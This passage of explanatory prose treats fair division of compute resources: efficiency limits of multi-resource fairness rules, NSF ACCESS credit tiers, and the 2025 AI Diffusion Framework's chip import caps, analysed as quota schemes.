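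With *m* types of resource, the rule may also achieve as little as 1/*m* of the maximum total value. Lou and Luo report that no rule with even one of the first two fairness properties, or with truthfulness, can guarantee a larger share. They therefore compare rules with the best division that is envy-free and gives everyone at least as much value as an equal division. For two resources and *n* evaluators, they present a new rule that has all four properties and achieves at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of that division's total value, or 5/6 for five evaluators. For three or more resources, no truthful rule that gives everyone at least as much value as an equal division can improve on the factor of *m*, even if it uses a lottery.

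Fixed proportions are a strong assumption, because an evaluator can sometimes use more queries to make up for shallower access. The rule also fails when evaluators need a minimum cluster size, because it may give each one the right mixture of resources in amounts too small to run anything. According to *Per-Server Dominant-Share Fairness (PS-DSF)* (2016), the rule reduces to max-min fairness when there is only one resource, so five evaluators that could each use the whole supply would again get 200 chips each.

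### Two real quota schemes

The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme awards researchers credits, which they exchange for time or storage on particular shared academic computers. When the programme began in 2022, a project could receive up to 400,000 credits in the lowest tier, 1.5 million in the second and 3 million in the third. The top tier had no fixed limit. Larger requests needed more justification.

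Credits are small enough to divide almost exactly equally, but the programme deliberately gives some projects more than others, and the third tier's ceiling is 7.5 times the first's. The programme therefore departs from the theorem mainly by treating claims as unequal. Having credits also doesn't guarantee that enough chips will be free at the same time, so a researcher with a large balance may still have to wait for a cluster.

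The American government planned a different kind of quota in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule it issued in January 2025. For most countries, the rule capped imports of advanced AI chips at the equivalent of about 50,000 leading chips through 2027. A government that reached a security agreement with the United States could have its cap doubled. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap, and close allies had no such cap. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

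One chip was only 0.002% of the basic cap, so indivisibility was negligible. But the cap was a maximum, not a minimum like a maximin share, and a country could receive no chips because the rule didn't oblige anyone to sell to it. The basic cap was also the same for large and small countries, which is equal treatment only if countries are the right claimants. If people were the claimants, a country with ten times the population would have ten times the claim.

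The caps could also have created a minimum-cluster problem. If a job needed 100,000 chips in one place, neither of two countries with 50,000 chips each could run it, but a country with the doubled cap could. The exemption for small orders would have helped users who needed a few hundred chips, but not a developer that needed one very large cluster.
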